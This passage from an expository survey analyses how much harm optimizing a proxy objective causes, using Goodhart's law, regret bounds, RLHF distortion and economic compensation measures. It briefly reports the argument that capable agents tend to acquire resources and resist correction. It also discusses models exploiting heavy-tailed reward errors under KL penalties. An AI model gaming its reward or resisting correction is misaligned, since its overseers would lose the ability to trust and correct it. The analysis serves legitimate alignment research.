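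Marklund and colleagues also prove a positive result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent now maximizes proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies, and a parameter for optimization pressure sets the balance between the two. For any positive number of bits, there is a proxy carrying at most that many bits, and a level of pressure, for which expected true reward exceeds contemporary value. The result requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. Similarly, true utility on the route from start B was higher at (8, 2) than at either end.

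Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist. The gain may be tiny, and the theorem does not specify when to stop. Neth considers the simple rule of stopping as soon as things get worse and looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell when effects are delayed, as with the grid. And if true utility falls from the first step, stopping promptly still leaves people slightly worse off than when they started.

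### No better than the start, or worse than it

Complaints that a proxy "stops working" often conflate ending up no better than the starting state with ending up worse than it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. In the paper's model, each option has a true goal G and a measure M = G + ξ, where ξ is an error. Optimizing means keeping only the options with the highest values of M. The natural baseline is an option picked at random, which represents no optimization.

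The results depend on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. In two of the cases studied, G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a random option has an average goal of 0.5. The standard deviation of the error is 1/256 of that of the goal. If the error is exponential, the average goal of the selected options rises to about 0.99 and stays there. If the error follows a power law, which makes huge errors more common, the average rises at first and then falls sharply. The highest scores then come from huge errors, so the average goal of the options with those scores returns to 0.5.

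| Error | Average goal under extreme selection | Loss against a random option |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, independent of the goal | 0.99 | −0.49 |
| Power law, independent of the goal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tail thicker for worse options | falls without limit | grows without limit |

The second row is a case of the strong law, but the harm is a decline from the peak, and nobody ends up worse off than with no optimization. Selection of this kind never does worse on average than a random pick, as long as the error is independent of the goal. An option with a higher goal value can pass any given cutoff with a less favorable error, so the options that pass are at least as good on average as the rest.

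Selection can push the average goal below the baseline only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, shown in the last row. The goal is never positive and averages −1, and the error has a mean of zero and the same variance for every value of the goal. But the error's tail is thicker for worse options, so the most extreme scores come mainly from very bad options, and the average goal of the selected options falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. Models with limited resources produce a different dependence. In the ten-unit example, when all the units are in use, a high score on x is possible only with little y.

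El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose designers underestimate how much the user's tastes will follow past recommendations. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure correlates with the goal at 0.8. The algorithm that scores highest on the measure scores only 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score among the candidates is 56,539. This is a severe loss against the optimum, but we cannot tell from these figures whether the user would have been better off with a randomly chosen algorithm.

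Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply similar reasoning to language models. Developers often train a model to score highly on a learned model of human ratings, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, which is the default policy here. They hope that a model close to the original won't behave much worse. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty may fail if the reward has a heavy tail. A model can behave exactly like the original nearly all the time and very rarely produce an output with an enormous reward. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while its divergence from the original is close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, true utility is no higher than before training.

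They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but the loss against the original model is about zero: the end result is "no better than not optimizing at all". If the errors have light tails and are independent of true utility, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit, provided that utility has no upper bound. They tested two open reward models of the time and found rewards consistent with light tails, but doubted that errors are independent of utility in practice. The tests are mainly of historical interest now, since the models were small and systems and training methods have changed a great deal.

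Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use "catastrophic" for the other extreme, in which the true goal falls without limit. They argue that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy leaves so many dimensions of human preference unconstrained, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization. The strong form supports stopping before the turning point, if one could find it, but does not by itself show that people would end up worse off than without the system. For that, Maier and colleagues rely on the further argument that capable agents will tend to acquire resources and resist correction whatever their goals.

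### Weighing losses more than missed gains

All these comparisons treat a loss of one unit from the baseline as equal to a missed gain of one unit. Many people think causing a loss is worse. In medicine, some statisticians have built this view into the utility function. Strzalecki (2026) criticizes the resulting function in *Hippocratic utility and Status Quo Bias*.

In Strzalecki's example, an old drug saves 10 percent of patients and a new one saves 20 percent. Hippocratic utility, named after the injunction to do no harm, assigns +1 to each patient whom only the new drug would save and −λ to each patient whom only the old drug would save, where λ > 1. If h is the share of patients whom only the old drug would save, then the share whom only the new drug would save is h + 10 percent, and the expected benefit of switching is 10 percent − (λ − 1)h.

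If λ is 3, doctors should switch when h is below 5 percent and keep the old drug when h is above 5 percent, although the new drug saves twice as many lives either way. Each patient in a randomized trial receives only one of the drugs, so h can't be determined from the trial data, and the data alone can't settle the choice. Defenders of Hippocratic utility accept that the choice depends on h even though the new drug saves more lives. Strzalecki reports that they consider the extra weight on some deaths ethically justified. Some of them apply that weight only to decisions about individual patients and hold that a policymaker should set λ to 1.

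Strzalecki's own objection is to the baseline. If the better drug had been the established one, the weighting would have favoured it, so a decision about people's lives depends on which drug was discovered first. Strzalecki grants that the extra weight may be justified when the alternative is no treatment. But if untreated patients would buy the old drug over the counter, "no treatment" leads to much the same deaths as prescribing it, and it is hard to see why the weighting should apply in only one of these cases. Doctors may also have good reasons to distrust a new drug, such as unknown long-term effects, but Strzalecki thinks they should model that uncertainty explicitly and keep it out of the ethical weight.

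The objection also applies to proxy optimizers. Suppose two communities would be at (3, 3) and (2, 2) under their present managers, and an optimizer would bring both to (10, 0). The first would lose 0.30 and the second would gain 0.33. With equal weights, the optimizer is better by 0.03 whichever arrangement is the baseline. If losses count 1.2 times as much as gains, the communities should keep their managers. But if the optimizer were already running, the same weighting would favor keeping it, because the second community would lose more from switching back than the first would gain.

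## Loss measured against the best achievable outcome

The best feasible state does not depend on the current arrangement, so Strzalecki's objection to status quo baselines does not apply to a loss measured from it. Decision theorists call this loss "regret", the true utility of the best available option minus that of the option chosen. For a proxy optimizer, this loss against the optimum is u(s*) − u(p).

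### When maximizing the proxy misses the optimum

Regret is never negative, but it can be zero. Neth rules out zero regret with a condition called Minimal Balance, which requires every feasible state with the highest true utility to have some unmentioned attribute above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, the proxy outcome has every unmentioned attribute at its lower bound, so under Minimal Balance it cannot be an optimum, and regret is positive. The ten-unit example satisfies the condition because its only optimum, (5, 5), contains five units of y.

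In one of Neth's examples, leaving an attribute out of the proxy causes no loss relative to the optimum. The attributes x and y can't fall below 0 and must satisfy 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20. True utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Raising x uses up a lot of the limit of 20 and adds only half as much utility as raising y by the same amount, so the optimum is about (0, 3.58). Maximizing y leads to the same state.

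If the proxy includes only one attribute, Minimal Balance holds exactly when regret is positive. If it includes several, regret can be positive even when Minimal Balance fails, because the proxy may trade off those attributes at the wrong rate.

Neth supports the condition with an analogy to bargaining, in which the attributes are parties dividing a fixed stock of resources and the unmentioned attributes are parties with no representative. A good division would still give the unrepresented parties something. The analogy is suggestive, but negotiators usually get something because they can walk away, and attributes can't. Diminishing returns are a better reason to expect Minimal Balance. In the ten-unit example, a plan with no y is easy to improve because the first unit of y adds far more than the tenth unit of x.

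Neth shows that the condition still holds under any transformation of true utility that leaves the best states the same, so people need to agree only on which states are best, not on how to rank the others. For the same reason, the condition doesn't measure how large the regret is. If true utility in the ten-unit example were √x + 0.1√y, the optimum would contain about 0.1 units of y. Minimal Balance would hold, and the regret from maximizing x would be 0.016.

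### What a better objective is worth

Suppose that the work of finding and maximizing the true objective lowers utility by c, so the result is worth u(s*) − c, compared with u(p) from the proxy. Neth concludes that the work is worthwhile only if c is at most the regret, which is 1.31 in the ten-unit example. If the work instead uses up some of the ten units, people can give up at most five, since the other five, split evenly, are worth as much as the proxy outcome.

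This rule assumes that people will otherwise run the proxy. They may also be able to leave things alone, which is the better alternative from start A, (8, 2). If they give up 1 unit of utility to get the true objective, they end up with 3.47, which is more than the proxy's 3.16 but less than the 4.24 they already have. They should give up at most 0.23. From start B, (2, 2), leaving things alone yields only 2.83, so the limit stays at 1.31. In general, the true objective is worth u(s*) minus the larger of u(s₀) and u(p).

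Most improvements to an objective are partial, and their value is the regret they remove. In the recommender example, adding a third attribute to the proxy raises true utility from 14.1 to 17.3, so measuring that attribute is worth up to 3.2 units of utility.

### A gain and a shortfall that both grow without limit

Regret can grow without limit while the loss against the starting state falls without limit. If the budget in the ten-unit example is m units and everything else is unchanged, maximizing x leads to (m, 0), which is worth √m. The optimum splits the budget evenly and is worth 2√(m/2) = √(2m), so regret is (√2 − 1)√m, or about 0.41√m. If people start at (2, 2) whatever the budget, their true utility at the start is 2.83, and their loss against that state is 2.83 − √m.

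| Budget m | Proxy outcome | Optimum | Gain over (2, 2) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 4.47 | 0.33 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 14.14 | 7.17 | 4.14 |
| 1,000 | 31.62 | 44.72 | 28.79 | 13.10 |
| 100,000 | 316.2 | 447.2 | 313.4 | 131.0 |

With 1,000 units, maximizing x makes people better off by 28.79 but leaves them 13.10 short of what they could have had. This shortfall is the regret, and both it and the gain grow without bound as the budget grows. This doesn't depend on the lower bounds, which stay at zero throughout. Regret is always at least as large as the loss against the starting state, so the loss cannot grow without bound unless regret does too.

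The size of the gain depends on what people would have done with the new resources. A start at (2, 2) with a budget of 1,000 leaves 996 units idle. If people would have used them without the optimizer, in the same proportions as at start A, they would have reached (800, 200), which is worth 42.43. Compared with that default, maximizing x leaves them 10.80 worse off. The gain of 28.79 is the right figure only if nobody could have used the resources without the optimizer, as might be true of a new technology that only the optimizer can operate.

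### How close a proxy has to be

To limit regret, one has to limit how wrong the proxy can be. Write û for the proxy, and suppose that it differs from true utility by at most ε in every feasible state. Regret is then at most 2ε:

1. u(p) is at least û(p) − ε, because the two functions are within ε of each other at p.
2. û(p) is at least û(s*), because p maximizes the proxy.
3. û(s*) is at least u(s*) − ε, because the two functions are also within ε of each other at s*.
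4. Together, these give u(p) ≥ u(s*) − 2ε.

The bound has a factor of 2 because the proxy may score the optimum ε too low and the selected outcome ε too high. For example, if a state worth 1 and a state worth 0 both score 0.5, ε is 0.5. An optimizer may then pick the worthless state, for a regret of 1, or exactly 2ε. The loss relative to the starting state is also at most 2ε.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove the bound for an agent that acts over time, with ε as the gap in expected total reward. The same lemmas appear in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). This version requires the proxy to be accurate only for the two policies being compared, but that is of limited help because one of them is the best policy, and designers who could identify it would not need a proxy. Small errors also add up over time. If the rewards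 differ by at most δ at each step, and the agent discounts future reward by a factor γ per step, the totals can differ by as much as δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step allows a regret of up to 2. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 100.

A proxy that omits an attribute usually cannot approximate true utility closely enough for the bound to be useful. In the ten-unit example, we can replace x with any increasing function of x without changing which state scores highest. But every such function gives the same score to all states with the same x. When x is 0, y can be anything from 0 to 10 and true utility ranges from 0 to 3.16, so a single score must be wrong by at least 1.58 in one of these states. The function √x + 1.58 is never wrong by more than that, so the best guarantee is a regret of at most 3.16, compared with an actual regret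 of 1.31.

More generally, ε is at least half of the largest change in true utility that the omitted attribute can cause by itself. The guarantee therefore weakens as that attribute is allowed to fall further. In Neth's curved example, if y can fall to −100, the bound on regret is 104.2 and the actual regret is 102.3. By this test, omitting an attribute is safe only if the attribute cannot affect true utility much. For example, if true utility is √x + 0.1√y, the bound is 0.32.

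The raw distance between two reward functions can mislead, according to Skalse and colleagues. Multiplying a reward by a thousand changes no decision, but it moves the function a long way. If every reward is tiny, a function and its opposite are close together, so an agent that optimizes the opposite has little regret in absolute terms even though it does the worst thing possible. They therefore divide regret by the difference in value between the best and worst policies. Their STARC distances first remove differences that don't affect how the reward functions rank policies, and then rescale both functions to a common size. The resulting distance bounds the worst-case share of value lost from above and below. They tested many such distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. A standard STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778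 for an earlier measure called EPIC. Computing the distance requires the true reward, so researchers can use it to evaluate methods on test problems but not to certify a proxy for preferences nobody has written down.

### Proxies that are right almost everywhere

In practice, developers compare a proxy with human judgments on a sample of cases. Skalse and colleagues note that this shows only that the proxy is accurate on cases like those in the sample, and optimization leads to different cases. Cross and colleagues study how much could go wrong between the tested cases. In their model, developers deploy an agent only if its value function is similar enough to people's, and the agent then optimizes with increasing power. They ask whether an η-catastrophic value function, one sure to bring human value to η or below, can pass this similarity test.

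The first case is a finite world in which all values lie between 0 and 1, and the test limits the share of states on which the agent and people disagree. If people value no state at exactly 1, an agent can agree with them about every state except the worst, value that one at 1, and so prefer it to all the others. The railway example has four settings, so the agent that prefers the crash passes a test that allows disagreement on a quarter of the states, and only requiring complete agreement excludes it. A junction with ten switches has 1,024 settings, so developers would have to keep disagreement below 0.1 percent, and with twenty switches below one in a million.

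The test can be looser if people consider some states perfect, with a value of 1. An optimizer might choose any of the states that the agent values most, and a function is catastrophic only if every optimizer's choice is bad. A catastrophic function must therefore undervalue every perfect state as well as overvalue the worst one. If 9 of 100 states are perfect and people distinguish at least three levels of value, the agent has to disagree with people about at least 10 states for its function to be catastrophic. But this minimum is partly a result of the strict definition. If a proxy is wrong only about the worst state and gives it a value of 1, that state ties with the perfect ones, and some optimizers will choose it.

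The railway example also shows how regret grows with optimizing power. Cross and colleagues' Boltzmann optimizer multiplies the initial probability of each state by e^(kg), where g is the agent's value for the state and k is the optimizing power, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose all four settings are equally likely at first, giving an expected human value of 0.5. With the agent that prefers the crash, expected human value is 0.49 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 10 and 0.006 at k = 50. Regret rises from 0.4 to nearly 0.9, while the loss against the random starting point rises from 0 to nearly 0.5.

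Cross and colleagues' result for continuous worlds is more pessimistic. States are now points in a box, and value functions are continuous and reach both 0 and 1. A proxy passes the test if, when developers sample states from a fixed distribution, there is only a small probability that its value for a state differs from people's by more than some tolerance. However small the tolerance and the probability, and whatever people value, some fully catastrophic proxy passes. To construct one, Cross and colleagues take people's value function and add a thin spike at its lowest point, along with smaller changes. Sampling rarely finds a thin enough spike, but an unlimited optimizer always does.

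This does not conflict with the 2ε bound, because the test permits large errors in a small region. If the agent's values were within 0.01 of people's values in every state, regret could not exceed 0.02, but regret can reach 1 if they are allowed to differ by more than 0.01 in even a millionth of the states.

In their third model, developers have specified every attribute, and the agent can be wrong only about the trade-offs. Whether a catastrophic proxy exists then depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. An η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. In the ten-unit example, the frontier is every way to use up the ten units, and its worst points are the corners, each worth 3.16. The proxy 100x + y leads to one of these corners, (10, 0), even though it includes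 both goods. Regret is 1.31, the same as when the proxy omits y.

No tradeoff proxy in the ten-unit example can bring true utility below 3.16, so people who start at (2, 2), far below the frontier, gain from all of them. Omitting an attribute can do no more damage than the worst possible weighting of all the attributes, as long as every attribute uses up resources, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. An optimizer then always ends on the frontier, so the same floor applies.

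Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic without qualification if it brings human value down to its lowest possible level, which makes the worst outcome another baseline. The crash is catastrophic in this sense, but (10, 0) is not, because it is worth 3.16 more than the worst state, (0, 0). A tradeoff proxy can be fully catastrophic only if some feasible state is neither better nor worse than any other on all attributes at once, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but "not terribly natural". Marklund and colleagues set their catastrophe threshold above this level. They note that an agent that maximized the negative of the true reward would typically do much worse than one with an arbitrary objective.

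Cross and colleagues show only that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strong test to be well aligned. Expected regret can be much lower than the worst case. Suppose that training gets one of the four railway settings wrong, chosen at random, and replaces its value with a random number between 0 and 1. The agent then prefers the crash only if the error affects the crash and the new value is above 0.9, which has a probability of 2.5 percent. With milder mistakes included, expected regret is 0.075, while the worst case is 0.9. A real estimate would need a probability distribution over the value functions that training produces. Cross and colleagues consider one that favours simple functions, but the probability of catastrophe could then be almost anything, depending on the programming language used to define simplicity.

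### Which optimum counts

So far, the optimum has been the best of all feasible states. For a language model, this would be a policy that always gives the best possible response, which training may be unable to reach. Developers usually limit the KL divergence of the trained model from the original model, called the reference policy. One can then compare the trained model with the best policy overall or with the best policy within the limit.

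Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure loss against the best policy inside the limit. They study training methods that learn from people's choices between pairs of responses. Users disagree, and each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the highest average utility of any policy inside the limit, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. This ratio is taken in the worst case over possible users, reference policies and limits. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility that was available.

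They assume that a user whose utilities for two responses differ by d prefers the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). The parameter β measures how reliably choices reflect utilities. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a single reward function to all the choices and trains the model to maximize it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward function but is equivalent in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback looks instead for a policy that users would prefer at least half the time to any other policy inside the limit. For large β, the bounds on distortion are roughly:

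| Method | No limit on distance from the reference policy | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | between β and β²/4 | at least exponential in β |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least β/2 | at least β/2 |

If users choose the worst response over the best one 1 percent of the time, β is about 4.60. The exact bound for Nash learning is then 2.34, so Nash learning achieves at least 43 percent of the average utility available. Without a limit, RLHF achieves at least 18 percent. With a limit, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound if developers pair responses for comparison unfavorably enough.

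No method can do better than β/2 from one comparison per user, because choices reveal too little about how strongly people feel. Suppose that 2.3 percent of users value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, and everyone else values that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. With β at 4.60, every response then wins half of its comparisons, so the data cannot identify the one with the highest average utility. That response is worth 0.023 on average and each of the others 0.0098, which is where the ratio of 2.34 comes from. But the regret is only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. High distortion can therefore mean that users miss most of a very small amount. (The ratio also depends on where the scale has its zero, which Gölz and colleagues fix by assumption.)

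A numerical version of their argument about RLHF shows how much the choice of optimum matters. A prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c. Ninety-five percent of users value a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, and the other 5 percent value b at 1 and the rest at 0. Average utility is 0.19 for a, 0.05 for b and 0.95 for c. The reference policy gives a and b equally often and almost never gives c. The limit allows training to shift all the probability to a or all of it to b, but c starts with so little probability that training cannot raise it noticeably.

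Suppose also that c appears in the comparison data 100 times as often as a or b. Then a and b mostly compete with c, and b wins slightly more often (5.9 percent of the time, compared with 4.8 percent for a) because its few supporters strongly prefer it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reward function fitted this way ranks responses by how often they beat a randomly drawn competitor, as the Borda voting rule does. So b gets a higher reward than a, and RLHF moves nearly all the probability to b. Nash learning would choose a, which beats b in 68 percent of direct comparisons.

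| Baseline | Average utility | Loss under RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Best policy inside the limit | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Best policy of all | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Developers choosing between training methods need the middle row, since no method that respects the limit could do noticeably better than 0.19. The remaining 0.76 is due to the limit itself, and it matters to developers considering a looser limit or a different reference policy. A looser limit would help in this example because c has both the highest reward and the highest average utility. It might not help in other cases, since the limit also protects users from errors in the reward function.

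Gölz and colleagues set a limit on distance from the reference policy in advance and hold every method to the same benchmark. They rejected comparing each policy only with policies no further from the reference than itself, because a method that always returned the reference policy would then be compared only with itself and would get a perfect distortion of 1 without learning anything. In practice, developers penalize distance instead of setting a fixed limit. For Nash learning with such a penalty, the guarantee uses the comparison that Gölz and colleagues rejected as a definition. The resulting policy gets at least 43 percent of the best average utility among policies no further from the reference than itself. A heavier penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference, so the guarantee compares it with fewer alternatives.

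## Loss measured by the compensation needed to undo it

When an optimizer moved a community from (8, 2) to (10, 0), the community lost 1.08 units of utility. Utility can't be handed over directly, so a third measure of the loss is how much more x, or how much y, the community would need to make up for it. The idea goes back to the economist John Hicks. In a series of articles from 1940 onwards, he revived the older concept of consumer's surplus and developed two measures of a change in welfare, the compensating and the equivalent variation, according to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics.

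Hicks applied them to changes in prices. *Non-monetary Valuation and the Perils of Potential Pareto...* (Lozada, 2022) defines them for changes in quantities in a world without money. That setting is closer to an optimizer that moves resources from one good to another.

### Before the change and after it

Suppose a change takes people from (x₀, y₀) to (x₁, y₁), leaves them worse off, and gives them no way to buy back what they lost. In units of x, the two amounts are:

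- Compensating variation, C: the extra x that people would need after the change to be as well off as before, so that u(x₁ + C, y₁) = u(x₀, y₀).
- Equivalent variation, E: the amount of x whose loss at the start would have been as bad as the change, so that u(x₀ − E, y₀) = u(x₁, y₁).

(Economists usually give both amounts the opposite sign, so that a harm is negative.)

For start A in the ten-unit example, the first equation is √(10 + C) = √8 + √2. The right-hand side equals √18, so people need 8 extra units of x. The second equation is √(8 − E) + √2 = √10, so E is about 4.9. The compensation is larger because it is added to ten units of x, where each further unit adds little. The equivalent loss comes out of the first eight units, which matter more, so fewer of them do the same damage.

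Measured in units of y, the compensation is smaller than the loss that would have done the same harm at the start. People at (10, 0) have no y, so 1.17 units of it would restore their old utility. At the start, they would have had to lose 1.89 of their two units to be as badly off as they are now. For people who begin at B, (2, 2), the change is an improvement, so the compensation is negative. They could give up 2 units of x after the change and be no worse off than before.

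The gap between the two amounts nearly disappears for small changes. If people at (8, 2) lose a tenth of a unit of y and get nothing in return, the compensation is 0.204 units of x and the equivalent loss is 0.201. If they lose both units of y, the amounts are 10 and 6. Lozada shows in general that for a small change, both amounts per unit of y lost are close to the rate at which people would trade the goods at the margin, which here is two units of x for one of y.

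Eight extra units of x may also be impossible to find, since this world has only ten units of resource, all in use. Lozada describes a similar case, in which two people share a fixed stock of apples and bananas and one loses bananas to the other. There may not be enough apples in the whole economy to make up for the loss. Compensation in y may not last, because an optimizer that is still running and can reach the 1.17 units of y will turn them into x.

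Hicks's original measures let people trade one good for another, which can greatly reduce the compensation they need. Suppose the optimizer stops at (10, 0), and people can then buy y at a price of q units of x. With W units of x to spend, the highest true utility they can reach is √(W(1 + 1/q)). To regain the utility of start A, they need W = 18q/(1 + q). At a price of 9, that is 16.2, so the compensation is 6.2. At a price of 2, it is 2. At a price of 1, people need only 9 units and already have 10, so they need no compensation. The figure of 8 applies when no amount of x will buy any y, as with an extinct species or a lost language.

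### Infinite compensation for a tiny loss

The compensation can be infinite even when people lose hardly any utility. Let true utility be u = (1 − e^−x) + 0.01(1 − e^−y), where neither good can fall below zero. The first good contributes less than 1 and the second less than 0.01, so utility lies between 0 and 1.01. With nine units to divide between the goods, an optimizer that maximizes x moves people from (8, 1) to (9, 0). True utility falls from 1.0060 to 0.9999, a loss of about 0.6 percent of the range. But without any y, utility stays below 1 no matter how much x people get, so no amount of x can restore the original utility.

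The same change is modest by other measures. About 0.94 units of y would repair it, and losing 3 of the initial 8 units of x would have been as bad. A loss smaller than 0.6 percent can also be impossible to compensate with x. If x stays at 8 and y falls from 1 to 0.9, people lose about 0.04 percent of the range, but no amount of x can compensate them because they have so much x that more of it can add almost nothing.

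Conversely, the loss of utility can be enormous when the compensation needed to undo it is small. Let true utility be ln x + ln y, again with ten units to divide. People start at (8, 2), and the optimizer lowers y to a bound just above zero and allocates the rest to x.

| Lower bound of y | Loss of true utility | Compensation in y | Compensation in x | Equivalent loss of x at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
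| 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.52 | 150 | 7.5 |
| 0.001 | 7.4 | 1.60 | 15,990 | 7.995 |
| 0.000001 | 14.3 | 1.60 | 16 million | just under 8 |

As the lower bound approaches zero, the loss of utility and the compensation in x both grow without limit, but 1.6 units of y are always enough to undo the loss. That is less than the two units people had at first, because they keep the extra x.

Anyone who reports a compensation therefore has to name the good it is measured in. Lozada suggests listing the value of a change separately in each of the other goods instead of choosing one as the standard. The choice matters even more when several people's compensations are added together. Lozada cites the economist Brekke's warning that using money as the standard favours the people who value money least, since it takes more money to express what they gain or lose.

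### What people would pay and what they would demand

For a harmful change, the equivalent variation is the most that people would pay to prevent it (their willingness to pay), and the compensating variation is the least they would accept to put up with it (their willingness to accept). People can't pay more than they own, but what they own doesn't limit how much they could demand. In the table above, people start with 8 units of x, so they can't offer more than 8 to stop the optimizer, even when they would demand 16 million to let it run.

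Sometimes no equivalent variation exists. In the ten-unit example, people at start A who gave up all their x would still have two units of y, with a true utility of 1.41. A change that left them at (1, 0) would lower their true utility to 1, so no loss of x alone would be as bad.

Lozada prefers the phrase "willingness and ability to pay" because a low offer may reflect poverty rather than indifference. Lozada's example is Cancer Alley, a polluted stretch of Louisiana where poor Black residents live because they lack the wealth to leave. The ten-unit example shows the same effect. Losing one unit of y would reduce utility by 0.41 units both for people at (8, 2) and for people at (2, 2), but the first group would give up as much as 2.17 units of x to prevent the loss, while the second would give up only 1.

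Economists long expected the two amounts to be close whenever the effect of the change on people's real income was small. Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, argued that for a change in quantity the gap also depends on how well other goods can take the place of the one at stake. The standard measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, which is high when people readily accept one good instead of another. Here is what the loss of one unit of y at (8, 2) is worth in x under four true utility functions:

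| True utility | Elasticity of substitution | Willingness to pay | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| √x + √y | 2 | 2.17 | 2.51 |
| ln x + ln y | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| −1/x − 1/y | 0.5 | 6.4 | infinite |

In the last row, the elasticity is low but not zero, and willingness to accept is infinite. Amiran and Hagen (2003) raised this possibility in *Willingness To Pay and Willingness To Accept*, a comment on Hanemann's article. The elasticity describes trade-offs near a single point, but an infinite gap depends on what happens far from that point, where extra x may add little utility. Hanemann agreed with them. Amiran and Hagen (2010) later called utility functions of this kind "directionally bounded" in *The scope trials*.

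*Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Shogren, Shin and colleagues, 1994) tested Hanemann's explanation with real money and 142 students at Iowa State University. Some students started with a small piece of candy and bid to trade it for a full-size bar. The others started with the bar and said how much they would accept to trade it for the small piece. In the first round, the average bid was 40 cents and the average demand was 51 cents. By the fifth round, the averages were 39 and 37 cents, close to the difference in shop prices.

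The same students then took part in a similar auction for lunch. One kind of food carried the usual risk of contamination with a particular pathogen, while laboratory screening had cut the risk in the other to one in 100 million. Everyone had to eat what they ended up with before leaving with their money. This time the gap did not close over twenty rounds, although Shogren and colleagues told the students the actual risks halfway through. In the last four rounds for salmonella, buyers bid 55 cents on average for the safer food, while sellers demanded $1.62 to give it up. For another pathogen, *Staphylococcus aureus*, the averages were 84 cents and $56.20, but the demands varied so widely that the difference was not statistically significant.

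These results fit Hanemann's explanation, since shops sell candy bars everywhere and nothing replaces health. But a tiny risk of illness also differs from candy in other ways, such as being harder to price. *The WTP/WTA Disparity* (2003) reports that standard economic models had not explained the experimental data well, and proposes that people also want payment for committing themselves before learning more about a good's value. Another explanation is that people value a thing more once they own it.

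People can demand more compensation for a loss than they would pay for an equal gain, even when their true utility function treats gains and losses alike. At start A, for example, they would pay 2.97 units of x for two more units of y, but would demand 10 units of x to give up the two they have. Lozada proves that this asymmetry always holds if each further unit of one good makes up for less and less of the other. It is separate from the asymmetry in Hippocratic utility, which adds an extra weight to losses.

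### Who is entitled to the starting state

Which amount to use depends on who is entitled to what. If people are entitled to stay at the starting point A, anyone who wants to run the optimizer needs their consent, and the relevant amount is the 8 units of x they would demand. If the operator is entitled to run it, people would have to compensate the operator for stopping, and the relevant amount is the 4.9 units they would offer. Suppose the operator's profit is worth 6 units of x. Even though people's preferences are the same under both rules, the optimizer would not run under the first, because the profit is less than the 8 units they would demand, but would run under the second, because the profit is more than the 4.9 units they would offer.

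The operator also benefits from acting first. Once the world is at (10, 0), people would give up only 4.9 units of x, out of the 8 they would get back, to return to start A. Before the change, they would have demanded 8 units to leave it. A survey of how much people would give up to reverse the change, taken after it happened, would therefore underestimate the compensation owed to those who had a right to the old state.

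Researchers still often use the lower amount. Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith report that most specialists in valuation surveys are reluctant to ask about willingness to accept, because they doubt the answers and are unsure when the question applies. Their paper sets out when it is the right question. Even after researchers settle who is entitled to the status quo, they still have to define the status quo, which is a problem when the world was already decaying.

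Economists also use compensation to judge a change that helps some people and hurts others. A change passes the Kaldor test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. It passes the Hicks test if the losers could not offer the winners enough to forgo it. Suppose two communities are at (3, 3) and (2, 2), and an optimizer would bring both to (10, 0). Afterwards, the first would need 2 extra units of x to be as well off as before, and the second could spare exactly 2. That would leave the second no better off than before, so the change fails the Kaldor test. Beforehand, the first would give up at most 0.95 units of x to prevent the change, and the second would want at least 1.06 to forgo it, so the change passes the Hicks test.

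Lozada shows that such contradictions can arise even when all the amounts are finite and affordable. Lozada also raises an ethical objection from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Neither test requires anybody to pay. The fact that the winners could have compensated the losers gives the losers no reason to consent to a change that leaves them uncompensated.

### How much of the resources goes to waste

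Debreu (1951), in *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization*, measures loss by the resources an economy wastes. The coefficient is the smallest fraction of the available resources that could keep everyone as well off as they are now. If it is 0.8, 80 percent of the resources would be enough, and Debreu calls the other 20 percent "dead loss". The measure keeps each person's satisfaction fixed, so it does not require weighing one person's gain against another's loss. When there is more than one resource, Debreu adds them up using the prices that would go with an efficient arrangement.

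An even split of m units gives a true utility of √(2m), so a state with true utility u is worth u²/2 units well spent:

| State | True utility | Worth in well-spent units | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum, (5, 5) | 4.47 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Start A, (8, 2) | 4.24 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Proxy outcome, (10, 0) | 3.16 | 5 | 0.5 |
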